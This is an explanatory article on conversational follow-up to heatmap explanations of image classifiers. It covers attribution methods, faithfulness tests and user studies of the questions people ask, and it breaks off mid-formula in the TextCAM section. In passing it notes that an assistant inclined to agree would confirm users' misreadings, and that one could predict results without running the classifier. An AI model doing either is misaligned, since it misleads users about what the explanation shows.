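# Conversational follow-up to static explanations of image classifiers

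## Image classifiers, static explanations and follow-up questions

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. The network computes a raw score for each category, and a final step, the softmax, converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), Google's Inception network gave one photograph a probability of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador", but the guitar was acoustic. These probabilities don't show which parts of the photograph caused the error.

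An explanation method is a procedure for supplying that missing information. Most methods in this field compute an attribution, a score for each pixel or region that is meant to show how much it contributed to the classifier's output. When drawn as colours over the image, the scores form a heatmap, also called a saliency map. A heatmap is a static explanation, which *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023) defines as a fixed, one-time explanation that leaves the user no way to interact further. A user who sees colour on the guitar's neck and none on its body may wonder why, but cannot ask. Conversational systems add an assistant, a dialogue system that takes follow-up questions. A follow-up question is anything the user asks in their own words after seeing the static explanation.

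How well an assistant can answer follow-up questions depends on what the explanation contains. Four explanation methods recur in the conversational studies, and they differ in what information they keep.

### Four attribution methods

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which process an image through a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps, small grids of numbers that are high wherever the layer detects some pattern, such as an ear or a stripe. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are most abstract but still have a position in the image. For a class c with raw score y, they measure how much y would change with each cell of feature map A, average this gradient over the Z cells of the map to get a single weight α, add up the weighted maps and set every negative total to zero (the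 ReLU step):

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

To illustrate the last step, suppose the layer has only two feature maps of four cells each, with weights for the class "cat" of 0.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second. A stronger signal in the second map therefore lowers the cat score.

$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}-0.5\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\;\xrightarrow{\;\mathrm{ReLU}\;}\;\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

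The right-hand column held evidence against "cat", but in the finished map it is zero, exactly like a region that made no difference. Readers therefore can't tell from this heatmap what counted against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values on purpose, because these are likely to belong to other objects in the picture and the maps located the target object less well with them left in. They also show how to recover the counter-evidence by flipping the sign of the gradients and running the method again. In the toy case, this yields zeros on the left and ones on the right. It requires a second computation on the classifier, because the first heatmap doesn't contain this information.

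A Grad-CAM map appears on screen as a soft blob of colour. For the VGG-16 network, the map has only 14 by 14 cells, stretched to the size of the photograph. Its inventors admit that the map can highlight a cat without explaining why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, needs no access to the inside of the classifier. It cuts the image into superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels, and makes many copies of the image with a random selection of patches greyed out. The classifier scores every copy. LIME then fits a simple linear model that predicts the classifier's score f from the list z′ of patches left visible (1 for visible, 0 for grey), choosing the weights w that minimise

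$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-w\cdot z'\big)^2$$

with at most K weights different from zero. The factor π makes copies close to the original image count for more. The usual picture shows the patches with positive weight and greys out the rest. With K set to 10, the explanation for "electric guitar" pointed to the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable. Patches with negative weight are missing from this picture too, although here the fitted model still contains them, so an assistant that can read the weights knows more than one that sees only the image. Other things escape LIME altogether. Its inventors mention a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro": the cue is the tint of the whole image, and no patch carries it. And where the classifier responds to combinations of patches, a straight-line fit may simply be wrong.

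The gradient by itself, without feature maps or masked copies, looks like an obvious source of pixel scores, since it measures how strongly the output reacts to a small change in each pixel. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show why it fails. Take a network with one input whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit for an output that it plainly caused. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a neutral baseline x′, for photographs normally a black image, moves in a straight line to the actual image x, and accumulates the gradients of the output F on the way:

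$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the one-input network, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so it averages one half. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole output. The scores always add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 steps along the path are enough.

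The picture gives each pixel its own score, which can be positive or negative. In a retinal photograph given to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the rims of the lesions scored positive and their interiors negative. With a black baseline, the first factor in the formula is zero for any black pixel, so the pixel scores zero however much the classifier depends on the dark shape it belongs to. Sundararajan and colleagues also state that the method does not address interactions between inputs or the logic that the network applies to them.

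SHAP borrows its formula from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players who share out the prediction:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big(f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big)$$

F is the set of all features, and f(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The formula gives the average change in output when feature i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features. One of their test cases is a made-up sickness score, which is 2 for a patient with fever and cough, 5 for a patient with exactly one of them and 0 for a patient with neither. Fever adds 5 to the score if it is added first and subtracts 3 if it is added second, so its average is 1. Cough also gets 1. These attributions correctly add up to 2, but they would lead a reader to expect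 the score to fall to 1 if the fever went away, when it would actually rise to 5.

An image has thousands of pixels, too many to try in every order. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose approximation, fits a linear model to masked copies of the image, much as LIME does, but derives its weights from the formula above. The resulting picture usually shows areas that raise the probability of the class in red and areas that lower it in blue, so it gives at least a visible answer to the question that Grad-CAM cannot answer. However, the approximation assumes that features are independent. It fills in the hidden parts of an image without regard to the visible parts, even though neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated.

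The four methods can disagree even when none of them is in error. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated Gradients gives the first input all the credit, because it is always the smaller one along the straight path from the baseline. The Shapley calculation behind SHAP gives each input half. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that no such method is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A user who asks which region mattered most may therefore get a different answer from each method, and a good assistant would have to say which one it is using.

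### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the classifier computes. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) say that an explanation should identify all the image regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. Faithfulness is separate from plausibility. A heatmap may closely match the outline of a tumour even though changing the tumour hardly changes the prediction, and a faithful heatmap may show that the classifier depends on something of no medical interest.

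The common test of a heatmap's faithfulness is deletion, which removes the highest-scoring patches first and measures how fast the classifier's confidence drops. A smaller area under the confidence curve indicates a better heatmap. The result depends heavily on how patches are removed, so a score means little without a description of the test. Poolpol and colleagues tested several heatmap methods on a classifier of breast MRI scans. When they painted patches black, the methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, while removing patches in random order scored 0.355, so the heatmaps seemed no better than chance. When they instead cut the patches out of the network's computation, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 against 0.512 for random order. The difference probably arises because blacked-out scans are unlike anything in the training data, so the network's confidence collapses whichever patches are removed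 first.

An older, cruder test has greatly influenced the field. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on the trained network at all. They replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top, and separately trained networks on shuffled labels. A heatmap that stays the same after such changes cannot be explaining what the network learned. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient changed, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, a popular method for producing crisp pictures, stayed almost the same when the weights were random, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Integrated Gradients fell in between. The outline of a bird remained visible, but the signs of the scores were scrambled.

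Later work has narrowed what one can conclude from these checks. They can expose a method that ignores the network, but they cannot certify or rank the others. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that pure noise scores very well, because separate samples of noise do not resemble each other. They also point out that Integrated Gradients passes if the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. *Playing the network backward* (2026) repeats the randomisation test and again finds Grad-CAM sensitive to the weights of convolutional networks, but warns that this does not make it faithful.

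### What people learn from a static heatmap

Even a faithful heatmap may not help the person looking at it. Early evidence was encouraging, but it came from an easy case in which the classifier had one flaw and the explanations highlighted it. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME explanations for the same predictions, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

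Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) set a harder task in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their 64 participants, all with a technical background, had to predict whether a network would report a cat or a horse in 14 new images. For each image they could study 12 similar examples. The network had classified six of these correctly, missed the animal in three and falsely reported it in three. Half of the participants saw heatmaps for the examples, but not for the new image. The heatmaps were made with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network to the pixels. Independently of whether they saw heatmaps, half of the participants saw the network's classification scores.

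Participants with heatmaps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045). The classification scores made no significant difference, and neither kind of information made people more confident. The gain from heatmaps was small, and the mix of images makes it look even smaller. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 images, so a participant who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%, though participants did not know the mix. Across all groups, participants predicted correctly 79.4% of the time when the network was right, but only 46.9% for false positives and 36.7% for false negatives. The paper's conclusion gives 49.2% and 43.8% instead, apparently for the heatmap group alone. The order of the tasks was not fully balanced, and Alqaraawi and colleagues decline to draw firm conclusions from this breakdown.

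The heatmaps did change what people talked about. Localisable features such as ears, legs and outlines made up 83.9% of the features participants named with heatmaps and 54.6% without them. Participants with heatmaps paid less attention to background and colour. This shift is not necessarily an improvement, because contrast and lighting can affect a classifier but a heatmap cannot show them at a particular location. A heatmap also does not show how far the score would drop if the ears were hidden, or which missing feature made the network overlook a horse, both of which are natural follow-up questions.

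### Three kinds of interaction

Zhang and colleagues group the methods researchers have tried for letting users do more than look at explanations by purpose. The first group aims to improve the classifier, and the user's understanding is secondary. The user looks at explanations and gives feedback, and the developer retrains the classifier on it. Ribeiro and colleagues had crowd workers strike out irrelevant words from the explanations of a text classifier. After three rounds, which took just under eleven minutes in total, the retrained classifier did better on new web pages.

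Interfaces with controls help users understand a classifier more directly. The user alters the input, for instance by masking the snow behind a husky, and sees how the output and the attributions change. Studies have found that this improves comprehension. However, it suits people who already know what to alter. Zhang and colleagues object that laypeople who do not know how inputs relate to outputs, or what an attribution shows, will get little from the controls.

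Free-form conversation lets a user ask what the colours mean, whether red is good, or why the dog's ear is blue, without first translating the question into an operation on the image. Some earlier dialogue systems also accepted natural language, but they matched each question to a limited set of expected intentions and answered from templates.

### The case for conversation

The theoretical argument comes from the study of how people explain things to each other. According to Zhang and colleagues, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo regards an explanation as a by-product of a conversation between the explainer and the person who wants to know. Tim Miller reviewed the social-science literature for AI researchers in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) summarises his view that explanations are contrastive (why this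 rather than that?), selective among many possible causes, and social, because the explainer fits them to the listener. A static heatmap does poorly on all three counts. The obvious question about the guitar photograph is why the network scored "electric" higher than "acoustic", and a heatmap for one class does not answer it. Someone has to notice that the question involves two classes and compare their explanations.

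Zhang and colleagues, who later tested conversation with 120 people, add a practical reason. Experts are bad at guessing what laypeople know, so any fixed text beside a heatmap will be too hard for some readers and too basic for others. Users also want explanations for different purposes, such as debugging the classifier or contesting its decision. In a conversation, the listener's questions show what they still need to know.

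Zhang and colleagues report that the decision-makers interviewed for *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (Lakkaraju et al., 2022) strongly preferred explanations in natural-language dialogue. In a survey described in the workshop abstract *Explanations*, domain experts said they didn't use explanation methods because the output was static and inflexible. These findings are good evidence that practitioners want interactive explanations, but weak evidence that they would benefit from them, because people are easily pleased by explanations. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites a finding from psychology that people notice when an explanation is missing but may be content with a "placebic" one, which is phrased like a reason but explains little.

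Mathur and Desai (2026) go further in *Explanations as Dialogues*, arguing that most conversational systems still treat dialogue as a way to deliver a finished explanation, even though timing, tone, the repair of misunderstandings and the history of the exchange help determine what the listener takes away. They call for research on what they call human-centred conversational explainable AI, and for evaluations that track an explanation through a whole exchange rather than having people rate it in isolation. Their essay is a provocation based on illustrative scenarios and contains no experiment.

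One of those scenarios also gives a reason to be cautious about dialogue. A traveller asks an assistant why it recommended a destination, and it replies that he had mentioned a child and a liking for the outdoors. He is satisfied, but he cannot know whether those remarks shaped the recommendation or the assistant constructed the reason afterwards. Explanations of an image classifier's decision are even further removed from the decision itself, because the assistant is usually a separate program from the classifier and may have only a heatmap to work from.

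## What people ask after seeing an explanation

A research group at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore made two collections of the questions people ask when they can respond to a heatmap in their own words. The group gathered both while testing whether conversation helps people understand image explanations.

### Two collections of questions

In the earlier study, Zhang and colleagues logged 397 questions in 60 conversations, half of them about a Grad-CAM heatmap and half about a LIME picture. The participants were university students and staff in subjects from sociology to civil engineering, and none had done research on AI explanations. They believed they were chatting with a machine, but human experts wrote the replies. Beside the chat box, participants saw a photograph, the classifier's prediction and the explanation, with short descriptions of the classifier, the explanation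 method and the picture it had produced. The questions fell into six categories (examples lightly shortened):

| Category | Questions | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basics of machine learning | 85 | 21% | What is a deep learning model? |
| Uses, performance and limits of classifiers | 68 | 17% | How precise is the classifier? |
| Reading the diagram | 16 | 4% | What do the red and blue colours mean? |
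| Basics of explanation methods | 95 | 24% | Can LIME be used without the internet? |
| How the explanation method works | 91 | 23% | Why doesn't LIME highlight the whole leopard? |
| Other explanations | 42 | 11% | What if the image contains both fish and humans? |

Only 16 questions were about reading the picture itself, and Zhang and colleagues infer that Grad-CAM and LIME pictures are fairly easy to understand. That inference is weak because the screen already showed a written description of the picture, and someone who has confidently misread the colours has no reason to ask what they mean. Zhang and colleagues also deliberately picked examples in which the explanation looked reasonable, so the collection contains few of the questions that a bad heatmap would prompt, such as why the wallpaper behind a cat is bright red.

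Two years later, *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 358 questions from 40 conversations with two chatbots. It added Integrated Gradients and SHAP to the explanation methods and sorted the questions into three categories. Of the questions, 87 (24%) were generic ones about machine learning and explanation concepts, and 168 (47%) were about the explanation on the screen, including how the method had produced it. The remaining 103 (29%) were "extended" questions, which come up once a user has understood the explanation, such as requests for a different explanation or a comparison between methods.

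The two papers categorize questions differently, which may partly explain why people seem to have asked the chatbots far more about the explanation in front of them than they asked the experts. The earlier paper puts questions about the limitations of Grad-CAM under the basics of explanation methods. The later one counts a question about the limitations of SHAP in practice as extended, and "Would the Grad-CAM get wrong?" as a question about the given explanation. It also has no separate category for the uses and limits of classifiers. The earlier paper's 397 questions can therefore be regrouped into the three later categories in several ways. The table below always counts the 68 questions on uses and limits as extended and varies only the category of the 95 questions on the basics of explanation methods.

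| | Generic | About the given explanation | Extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations, as published | 24% | 47% | 29% |
| Expert conversations, the 95 counted as generic | 45% | 27% | 28% |
| Expert conversations, the 95 counted as about the given explanation | 21% | 51% | 28% |

The two collections look almost the same in the last row. That regrouping goes too far, because the later paper lists "What are explanation methods?" as generic, but it shows how much the comparison depends on a single category. If the 68 questions on uses and limits are counted as generic instead, the extended share in the expert conversations drops to 11%. Neither paper reports how well independent coders agreed on the categories. The explanation methods and the source of the answers also changed between the studies, so the counts can't show that people question machines differently from how they question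 experts.

The earlier collection shows more firmly that about half of the questions (202 of 397) were about the explanation rather than the classifier. These questions covered how to read the diagram, the basics of explanation methods and how those methods work.

Different users would probably ask a different mix of questions, since the participants in both studies had no task of their own beyond the experiment. Kim, Watkins and Russakovsky (2022), in *Help Me Help the AI*, interviewed and surveyed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds, and found that they cared more about practically useful information, such as how to give the app better input, than about technical details. The interface also influences what people ask. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), 61 users of an assistant for loan decisions typed 1,946 queries, and about 40% of these drew on five hint questions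 the researchers had supplied.

### Body heat and other misreadings

Several participants in the expert conversations thought that Grad-CAM's heatmap measured the temperature of the animal in the photograph and that the classifier used this temperature to recognise it. One asked "how do they figure out the heat since the animal isn't generating heat", and another wanted to confirm that "a heat sensor is not required". Others wondered why lifeless objects were warmer than their surroundings. Zhang and colleagues quote four people who had this idea, out of only 30 who discussed Grad-CAM.

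The "heat" in a heatmap is a metaphor for attribution scores, but people understandably mistake it for temperature. Thermal cameras also produce pictures that run from blue to red, and in a photograph of an animal the red area often does cover the animal. Nothing on the screen contradicts this reading until someone asks about an object that gives off no heat.

Other participants mistook the explanation method for the classifier. One asked, "Swin transformer uses LIME model?" Swin Transformer was the neural network that had classified the photograph. Another asked whether the explanation method is "what the model uses to classify". But LIME runs only after the classifier has made its decision. A user who confuses the two will blame the classifier for flaws in the explanation, or assume that the explanation must be right because it is the decision process. The vocabulary encourages this confusion,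 because LIME fits a small model of its own and both papers sometimes use the phrase "explanation model".

One participant, who understood the difference between the classifier and the explanation model, asked how anyone can be sure that both follow the same logic if they are trained separately. This participant had no background in the field but was raising the question of faithfulness.

Zhang and colleagues admit that they often could not anticipate what participants would ask. They attribute this to the "curse of knowledge", a term from economics for the difficulty informed people have in imagining not knowing something. Specialists no longer associate "heatmap" with temperature, so it doesn't occur to them to say that temperature isn't involved. For example, the later study's instructions to its chatbots describe Grad-CAM's bluer colours as low importance and its redder colours as high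 importance, but don't mention that the heat is figurative. A list of frequently asked questions written in advance by the same specialists would probably have the same gap.

The misconceptions came to light because participants could say what they understood. Several ended a statement with "right?" or "correct?", as in "basically using heat to predict what is the input right?" An assistant that tends to agree with its users would confirm errors phrased this way.

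### The question bank

Researchers had a list of likely questions before anyone collected real ones about images. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, compiled what they called a question bank, a set of typical questions that users might ask about an AI system. They started from the available explanation techniques and worked out which questions each could answer. The result had nine types. Three ask for descriptive facts about the system: its training data, its output and its performance. "How" asks about its overall logic. The other five concern a single decision:

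- **Why** did the system give this prediction?
- **Why not** a different one?
- **What if** the input changed in a particular way?
- **How to be that**: what change, usually the smallest, would produce a different prediction?
- **How to still be this**: what change, usually the largest, would leave the prediction as it is?

Liao and colleagues match saliency methods to only one type of question, "why". They then discussed their question bank with 20 designers and other practitioners at IBM, who commonly reported that the available techniques answered "why" but not "why not". One, who worked on clothing sales, complained that LIME might identify a boot cut as the reason a garment would not sell, but could not show her whether a skinny cut would have sold better.

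The interviews produced 170 user questions, and the question bank covered 124 of them. The questions it missed included requests to define a term and follow-ups about why the system used a certain feature. Liao and colleagues added these under "others" and remarked that both may arise naturally once explanations become interactive.

Many questions in the conversations about images don't fit the bank's nine types. "What is a deep learning model?", for example, is a request for a definition. Most of the 202 questions about explanations and explanation methods don't fit either, because the bank covers what people want to know about an AI system, not about a picture that explains it. Other questions fit well. "How does the model know what features to extract?" is a "how" question, and the 68 questions on uses and limits belong mainly under performance and output. A participant in the chatbot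 study asked what would happen if important parts of the animal were blocked, which is a "what if" question. People have little need to ask "why", since the static explanation already answers it. None of the examples printed in the two papers is about why the classifier rejected another class or what would change its prediction, although both papers' definitions allow such questions.

These questions can be important even though they are rare. The IBM practitioners could recall only three user questions of the "what if" and "how to be" types, but few commercial products offered such explanations at the time, and Liao and colleagues note that people may want a kind of explanation only after learning it exists. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) gathered 1,893 questions for household robots from 100 people. Questions about how a robot would handle difficult situations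 were less common than questions about the details of a task, but participants ranked them as the most important for a robot to answer.

Because the bank's questions came from the technical literature and from designers, Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, tested it on people using a system. They recorded 12 art historians thinking aloud for about 25 minutes each while searching museum collections with an image-retrieval program, and did not prompt them to ask for explanations. The recordings yielded 11 questions that were missing from the bank, including what a button does, where a recommended picture comes from and who built the system. The researchers also had trouble telling some of the bank's questions apart. For example, "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?" often fitted the same remark. *SimXAI*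 (2026), a study of conversational explanation, still drew on the bank's categories for the questions in its user test.

### What an answer requires

For someone building an assistant, the topic of a question matters less than what it takes to answer it. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021), a sequel to the question bank, lists what an answer to each type of question should contain and which techniques can supply it. A user might, for example, see a photograph that a classifier has labelled "Siamese cat", with a Grad-CAM heatmap that is red over the face and blue everywhere else. Follow-up questions about an image like this should be divided more coarsely, into four groups: those that general knowledge can answer, those that require reading the particular picture, those that require a new computation on the classifier, and those that the explanation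 cannot settle.

The assistant can answer **general knowledge** questions without looking at the photograph. For example, a user might ask, "Does the red mean that the cat's face is warm?" Red marks a high score, not warmth, and a photograph of a porcelain cat could produce the same red patch. Questions about what a neural network is, or how LIME differs from Grad-CAM, also belong here. Most of the questions in the expert conversations probably do too, since the basics of machine learning and of explanation methods alone account for 180 of the 397. The assistant needs correct background knowledge and has to notice the false assumption in a question. Explaining how Grad-CAM works without mentioning temperature would not correct the user's mistake about the cat.

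Some questions are about what the picture shows, such as "Which part of the cat counted most?" To answer that it was the face, the assistant has to know that red marks high scores, find the red area and recognise what lies beneath it in the photograph. With LIME, it has to look for yellow outlines instead, which mark the important patches. The assistant must also avoid adding detail. A red patch over the face does not show that the classifier responded to the blue eyes, since a coarse heatmap may cover the eyes, nose and surrounding fur with a single blob.

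Some questions need a new computation, such as "Would it still say Siamese cat if the face were hidden?" From the heatmap, a user can guess that the score would fall, but not how far or which class might replace it. To find out, a program has to cover the face and run the classifier again. Suppose the probability of "Siamese cat" drops from 0.90 to 0.40 and "Egyptian cat" rises to 0.35. The assistant can then report that the label stays the same, but with much lower confidence. It should also mention how the face was covered, since that can change the result.

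The types of request in the question bank take different amounts of work. A "what if" about one specified change takes a single new run. "How to be that" requires searching many possible changes for a small one that changes the label to "Egyptian cat", and "how to still be this" requires searching for a large one that keeps the current label. "Why not Egyptian cat?" requires comparing the two classes. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) explains why the original heatmap can't replace that comparison. Fur texture, for example, may separate a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the classifier chose "dog" over "cat". Likewise, the red patch on the face may reflect what makes the animal a cat and not what makes it Siamese.

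**Admitting the explanation's limits.** The question "Was it the dark colour of the face or its shape?" can't be answered from a heatmap, which shows only places, because colour and shape occupy the same place in the photograph. The assistant might offer to recolour the face and run the classifier again, but it has to admit this limit first, because otherwise the user may go on believing that the heatmap had settled the matter. Further tests won't fully resolve every such question. The participant who asked how anyone could be sure that LIME follows the classifier's logic could have learned how closely LIME's scores match the classifier's on altered copies of the image, but a close match would not prove that the two work in the same way.

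People do not reliably notice when they have reached the limit of what an explanation can tell them. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes a test in which 50 online workers looked at heatmaps for photographs with captions in them and judged whether the picture or the caption had mattered more to the network. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) reports that people interviewed about credit decisions often made things up to fill gaps in an explanation.

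It isn't always clear from the wording of a question which kind of answer it needs. A user who asks "Why is the tail blue?" could want an explanation of the colour scale, which the assistant can give from general knowledge, or could want to know whether the tail counted against "Siamese cat". Grad-CAM drops counter-evidence, so in the second case the assistant would have to acknowledge that the map doesn't show this and run the method again with the gradients reversed. An assistant that picks the wrong kind of answer can still sound convincing, for example when it predicts from general knowledge how hiding the face would change the result, without running the classifier.

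Zhang and colleagues conclude from their transcripts that an assistant should have broad knowledge of AI and explanation methods, be able to interpret diagrams, and be able to generate new explanations on request. These three abilities correspond to the first three kinds of answer. Their list omits the ability to recognise when the explanation cannot support an answer, perhaps because they had chosen examples in which the explanations looked sound.

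## How the assistant reads a heatmap

When an assistant tells a user that a classifier chose "Siamese cat" mainly because of the face, errors can enter at three steps. The explanation method may produce a map that misrepresents the classifier, the assistant may misdescribe the map, and the user may take the words to mean more than they do. None of these errors is visible in the sentence itself, so each step needs its own test. Deletion tests and sanity checks cover the step from classifier to map, but they can't catch an assistant that misreads an accurate map.

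### From classifier to map: one name, many maps

For some classifiers, knowing which explanation method was used is not enough to tell what the map shows. Grad-CAM needs the feature maps of a convolutional network, and a vision transformer has none. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token. In every layer, an operation called attention mixes information between tokens, so a token deep in the network no longer describes only its own patch. Many vision transformers also have a class token, which does not correspond to any patch and gathers information for the final decision.

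To run Grad-CAM on a vision transformer, a programmer has to choose a substitute for the feature maps. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, list six candidates within a layer, including the tokens before attention and the table of attention strengths. The programmer also has to pick a layer and decide whether the weights come from the gradients of the patch tokens or of the class token. For ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, these choices give well over 100 possible maps of the same photograph and class. When Wall and colleagues drew them for a picture of a terrier, some maps highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Some maps from the last layer were nearly blank, because only the class token goes on from there to the classification step and changing a patch token at that point doesn't affect the score.

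Wall and colleagues audited 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. Only 26 justified the adaptation or explicitly relied on earlier work that did, while 101 cited only methods for convolutional networks. The 26 papers did the calculation in 13 different ways. The sample comes from a few openly accessible venues, and Wall and colleagues do not declare any one adaptation correct.

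The architectures in the audit include the Swin Transformer, which was the classifier in the main experiments with conversational explanations. Swin is a milder case than ViT-B/16 because it has no class token and averages its patches at the end, so the cause of ViT-B/16's blank maps should not apply to it. But Grad-CAM still requires choosing a layer and a place within it, so the name alone doesn't identify what the participants saw. An assistant that recites the textbook account, with its convolutional feature maps, would describe the wrong computation.

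### A picture, a grid or a list of regions

An assistant can receive the heatmap as a coloured overlay on the photograph, as the raw grid of scores, or as a list of named regions, each with its share of the total score.

The overlay is what the user sees, and any vision-language model, a model that takes images and text as input and produces text, can accept it. However, the model has to translate the colours back into scores, and the colours partly hide the object it has to name. The colours are also relative, because software typically rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, so the highest-scoring spot appears red even if all the original scores were low.

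With the raw grid, the assistant doesn't have to guess values from colours. A 14 by 14 Grad-CAM map is only 196 numbers, and a program can find the largest one exactly. But the numbers don't show which part of the scene is in each cell, so the assistant still has to line the grid up with the photograph.

With a list of regions, another program has already done this. A segmentation model, which outlines objects or their parts, supplies a mask for each region, with 1 inside and 0 outside. Here is a made-up map A of the cat photograph, with a mask M for the face:

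$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&5&4&0\\1&4&3&1\\1&3&2&1\\0&1&1&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1&0\\0&1&1&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the two grids cell by cell leaves only the scores on the face, which add up to 5 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 16. The whole map adds up to 32, so the assistant can say that about half the weight lies on the face. The body, in the four cells below the face, gets 7 (22%), and the background gets the remaining 9 (28%).

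Every step of this calculation discards something:

- **Adding up the scores** removes their positions, so the list no longer shows that the upper half of the face scored higher than the lower half.
- **Dividing by the total** removes the strength of the map. Scores ten times smaller would also give 50%.
- **Writing the sentence** leaves out the size of the face. Half the weight on a quarter of the picture is a concentration, but half the weight on half the picture would be no concentration at all.
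- **Choosing the regions** hides the bottom right cell. It scores 4, as much as the average cell of the face, but it disappears into a background that averages 1.1. If that cell contains a photographer's watermark, the user has missed the most important thing in the map.

Totals are also harder to interpret when a method gives both positive and negative scores. A region containing scores of +5 and −5 has a total of zero, just like a region that made no difference. Percentages of the map's total become meaningless when its positive and negative scores nearly cancel out.

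Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, produce such lists, which they call Segment Attribution Tables. They summarize each region mainly by its mean score, the sum of the scores inside the mask divided by the number of pixels there. In the example, the face gets 16/4 = 4 and the body 7/4 = 1.75. They drop the sign of the mean, so a region that counted strongly against the class ranks as high as one that counted just as strongly for it. An assistant that reads only this value can't tell the two apart. The tables also record each region's size, position and total score. In their main test on photographs, they widened the masks by two pixels because the highest scores tended to lie along the edges of regions.

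Using the mean makes small regions visible. Hinns and Martens trained classifiers to tell zebras from horses after stamping a watermark into a random corner of some zebra photographs. The tables clearly showed the watermark's influence once 15% of the zebra images carried it, while accuracy stayed fairly stable until the share passed 25%. But the assistant can mention only what is on the list of regions to look for, and the watermark appeared in the tables only because the researchers had included it among the twelve regions on that list, in place of "neck".

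*MOXIE* (2026), a study of biomedical image classifiers, points out that researchers often choose one segmentation in advance and never vary it, which makes it hard to know how much of an explanation's quality comes from the segments. Explain Any Concept, a method described in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025), calculates Shapley values for whole segments instead of averaging a finished pixel map. The method still depends on the segments, and Hinns and Martens note that its segmentation model does not name them.

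### TextCAM: finding words for what the classifier used

None of these formats can show whether the colour or the shape of the cat's face mattered. In *TextCAM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) look for the answer in the classifier's channels, the separate feature maps that Grad-CAM and related class activation methods add together.

TextCAM first works out what each channel in the classifier responds to. It runs the training images through the classifier and, for channel j, collects the images with the strongest response and an equal number with the weakest. It then passes both sets through CLIP, a model that maps images and matching captions to nearby vectors in a shared space. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical technique, finds the direction p in this space that best separates the two sets. For a channel that responds to stripes, p should point roughly towards the vector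 for the word "striped".

To explain one photograph, TextCAM multiplies each direction by the channel's average activation a in that photograph and by its weight w for the class c, taken from Grad-CAM or a similar method. It then adds up the results:

$$T_c=\sum_j w_j^c\,a_j\,p_j$$

The last task is to express this vector in words. The columns of a matrix E hold the CLIP vectors of all the candidate words, and TextCAM looks for non-negative amounts ω of each word that minimise

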